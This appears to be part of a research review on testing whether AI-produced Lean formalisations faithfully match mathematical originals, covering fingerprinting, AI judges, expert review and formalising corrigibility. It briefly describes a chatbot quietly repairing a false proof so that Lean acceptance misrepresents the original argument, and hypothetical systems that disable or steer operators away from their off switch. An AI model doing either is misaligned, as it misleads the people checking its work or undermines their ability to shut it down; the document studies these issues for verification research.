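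A library of existing proofs can also provide tests. Kim, Han and Hwang (2026), in *Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving*, asked AI models to write a theorem that other theorems in a Lean library depend on. They put the new version into the library and checked whether everything that depended on it still compiled. If a model writes a + b = a + b where the library needs a + b = b + a, Lean accepts the theorem, but later proofs break. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model and the best of those tested, wrote theorems that compiled 80.3% of the time but passed the check on all dependent theorems only 38.9% of the time. Some failures may be harmless, since a correct theorem can also break a later proof that needs it written in a different form. The test also needs an existing library, which agent foundations mostly lacks.

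### Compare independent definitions

A further test is to have two people, or two different AI models, define the same concept without seeing each other's work, and then try to prove the definitions equivalent. If they are not equivalent, a prover may be able to find a case where they differ, which the two authors can then discuss. The test is good at catching slips, since two people rarely make the same typing mistake, but it won't catch a misconception they share. It also roughly doubles the work of writing the definition, and the equivalence proof may be difficult.

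Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, propose a method for when there is only one formal version and a written original. They call it bidirectional provability fingerprinting, and it compares what a statement implies, and what implies it, with what one would expect from the original:

1. A program makes damaged copies of the original statement, for example by dropping an assumption or swapping "for every" and "there is".
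2. An AI model writes probes, which are claims that should be related differently to the original and to a damaged copy. For instance, a probe might follow from the original but not from the copy.
3. Another model translates the probes into Lean, and a program discards any that don't compile.
4. Automatic proof methods spend up to 30 seconds on each question of whether the formal statement implies a probe or a probe implies the statement.
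5. A program compares the results with the expected pattern and gives the formal statement a score between 0 and 1. Low scores lead to rejection and middling ones to human review.

The method detected 89.6% of the statements that the researchers had deliberately damaged, while wrongly flagging 3% of the good ones. An AI judge with the same rate of false alarms detected 63.3%. The researchers also used the method's score to choose among four translations by an AI system. If none was good enough, they gave the system a failed probe as a hint. The share of unfaithful translations fell from 19.4% to 10.3%.

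However, the method has a logical weakness when applied to whole theorems. If a prover can prove both F and G, it can also prove that F implies G, by ignoring F and proving G, and that G implies F in the same way. A perfect prover could therefore prove that all provable theorems are equivalent. One of Mohammad and Sheikh's examples is the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set has a highest point. A mistranslation states only that for each point y there is a point x where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because x can be y. Both statements are provable, so each implies the other. The method can separate them only because its proof techniques are weak, so a stronger prover could make it less useful.

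Definitions don't have this problem. "Multiple of 2" and "multiple of 4" give different answers for 6, so no prover, however strong, can show that they are equivalent. Fingerprints may therefore suit definitions better than they suit the theorems that Mohammad and Sheikh tested.

They also acknowledge that the method can't detect what they call convention drift. In their example, the original statement is that a structure-preserving map between groups is one-to-one if only the identity maps to the identity. The translation replaced groups with monoids, which are like groups except that their elements need not have inverses, and the method rated it as faithful. This is worse than a difference in convention, because the claim is false for monoids. Take the numbers 0, 1 and 2, combine any two by keeping the larger, and send 0 to 0 and both 1 and 2 to 1. Only 0 maps to 0, but the map isn't one-to-one.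 A direct search for a counterexample would have caught this.

### How good are AI judges?

Expert review is the most expensive test, so many projects use AI models as judges instead. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called FaithAlign to measure how well models judge faithfulness. Each of its 460 items pairs a piece of mathematical text with a Lean version and any context needed to understand them. Four experts marked which phrases corresponded to which parts of the code and whether each match was faithful, and the models had to do the same.

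The main score, called F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the reported defects that are real, and recall is the share of the real defects that the model reports. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a file has ten defects and a judge reports five, of which four are real. The judge's precision is 80%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 53%. If it reported only one defect, and that defect was real, its precision would be 100%, but its recall would be 10% and its F1 18%. A judge therefore can't get a high F1 by reporting only the most obvious defects, or by flagging everything. FaithAlign also gives partial credit when a judge marks roughly the right passage.

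GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the eight models, with an F1 of 47.8% for defects. It found every defect in 34.3% of the faulty items but in only 4.5% of those with two or more, so it must have found the defect in about 71% of the items with just one. When an item had two defects, it found exactly one of them 68% of the time, so finding the first seems to make it less likely to find the second.

The model was much better at deciding whether an item had any defects. Its verdicts were right 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items. An AI judge can therefore be quite good at detecting that an item is flawed, but fixing the defects it lists may leave others in place. Running it again is of limited help, because nearly two-thirds of defects, across the models, went unnoticed in all three attempts.

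Feng and colleagues also removed the context from some items, which left 85 with more than one reasonable reading, so the right answer was "undecidable". GPT-6 Astra gave that answer only 28.2% of the time. It usually made its own assumption about the missing context and gave a definite verdict. It could judge either reading almost perfectly when the reading was stated explicitly.

Judges also make different mistakes. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol never accepted a weaker statement, but it recognised only 52.4% of the good statements. Giving a judge more information doesn't always help. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), GPT-5.2 accepted only eight of 16 translations that people had judged faithful, and giving it the relevant definitions from Mathlib did not change any of those verdicts.

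Combining different checks lets fewer wrong statements through but flags more correct ones. In Mei and Douglas's main dataset, 15.7% of the statements that GPT-5.5 accepted were wrong, compared with 4.8% for their combination of AI judges, numerical tests and vacuity checks. But the combination flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5 alone. That trade-off is reasonable if people have time to review the flagged statements.

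### What experts can check

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) and *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* both argue that people should check the statement and leave the proof to software. Checking the statement still takes effort, because people must also understand the definitions and assumptions, but it is a smaller job than the week-long review of the whole code that Ilin and Nugent describe.

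Experts sometimes catch many errors that AI judges miss. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes the reaction to Meta's announcement that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. The project's paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had formal versions, but a reader who went through them wrote that he couldn't find one without a fatal error.

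Experts make mistakes too. One item in FaithAlign comes from ProofNet, a benchmark that experts compiled. The textbook's theorem covers vector spaces over both the real and the complex numbers, but ProofNet's Lean version covers only the complex case. Other experts later noticed the error. It was easy to miss because the textbook explains its notation several pages earlier, where someone reviewing only the theorem would not see it.

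### Can a program guarantee a faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI system can translate mathematics into Lean faithfully in every case. They imagine a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials that have whole-number coefficients. The author picks one, p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

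The algebra is easy, but r exists only if there is such an n. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, for example, no such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always solve the equation. A faithful translator should then refuse to translate the passage, but a careless one could use Lean's function for the smallest member of a set, which returns 0 if the set is empty. Then n would be 0, r would be 1, and Lean would accept the proof.

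So a perfectly reliable translator would have to determine, for every polynomial on the list, whether n exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this when k is 9 or more, even if it is given the answers to the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of telling whether any given program will eventually stop. They also construct versions of the passage that are harder still, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

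The theorem seems right, but it limits practice much less than the phrase "harder than any computational problem" suggests. It applies to a translator that must always either produce a faithful translation or correctly declare that none exists. It does not apply to one that can say "I'm not sure that n exists" and ask the author, or to one that starts the theorem with "if such an n exists, then", which is arguably what the author meant. Human readers have no general method for these polynomials either. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, even though no program can solve the halting problem for all programs.

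Most of the mistakes researchers have found in AI translations are more ordinary, such as a missing assumption or a weaker conclusion, and people can usually recognise them once someone points them out. The theorem does rule out a fully automatic test that is right about every possible definition. But a test can be very useful without that guarantee, as long as it sometimes passes hard cases on to a person.

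Bastounis and colleagues also looked for differences between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. One is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns undoing a certain kind of derivative. To control the first m derivatives of the result, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the original function, whereas the Lean code uses m + 5. The two proofs estimate an infinite sum differently, and the Lean version is weaker because it requires one more derivative. A later estimate about pressure also differs, both in the bound and in the argument for it.

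Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge that none of this affects the theorem that Lean checked, and they don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. The weaker estimate was evidently enough for the Lean proof. They argue that Lean verified the argument in the Lean proof rather than the one in the paper, so a reader who wants to use the stronger estimate has to check it separately.

They show how easily this can happen with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave a chatbot a false proof to put into Lean, which used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, an expression that equals −1 when x is 0. The chatbot corrected the factors and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might think the original argument was sound.

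A definition can differ from its description in the same way. A paper might describe a corrigible system as one that never interferes with its off switch, while the Lean code only requires it to obey the switch. The theorem would still be true of systems that meet the Lean definition, but readers would be mistaken about which systems those are.

### What works without an agreed definition?

Some of these tests don't require agreement about what the concept means. Researchers can freeze a definition of agency before the proof search as easily as a definition of continuity. They can also show that something satisfies the definition and run a vacuity check on the proofs. These tests would catch a definition of corrigibility that nothing could satisfy, but not one that was too wide or too narrow.

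Back-translation, fingerprints and AI judges can help confirm that the Lean code matches what the researcher wrote in English, and an expert in Lean can confirm it more reliably. None of them can confirm that the English captures corrigibility. An AI judge may even hide this gap, because "undecidable" is often the right verdict when the meaning of a term is unsettled, and GPT-6 Astra usually failed to give that verdict.

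Test theorems are the hardest to replace. The Yang–Mills committee could write stronger tests because its members knew what the theory had to look like. Researchers in agent foundations have few such theorems, but they have some clear cases. People who disagree about how to define an agent may still agree that a stone isn't one, and that a system which disables its off switch isn't corrigible. Researchers could publish a list of such cases, including ones that should fail, before anyone writes a definition, and then require every candidate definition to classify them correctly. A definition could do so and still be wrong about an AI system much more capable than any on the list.

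Comparing independent definitions is also still useful for corrigibility. A disagreement may mean that two researchers had different ideas in mind, whereas in established mathematics it usually means that somebody made a mistake. Suppose one definition requires a system to obey its off switch, and another also requires it not to influence whether anyone presses the switch. A prover could show that the two definitions disagree about a system that always obeys the switch but persuades its operators never to press it. The researchers would then have to decide whether to call that system corrigible.
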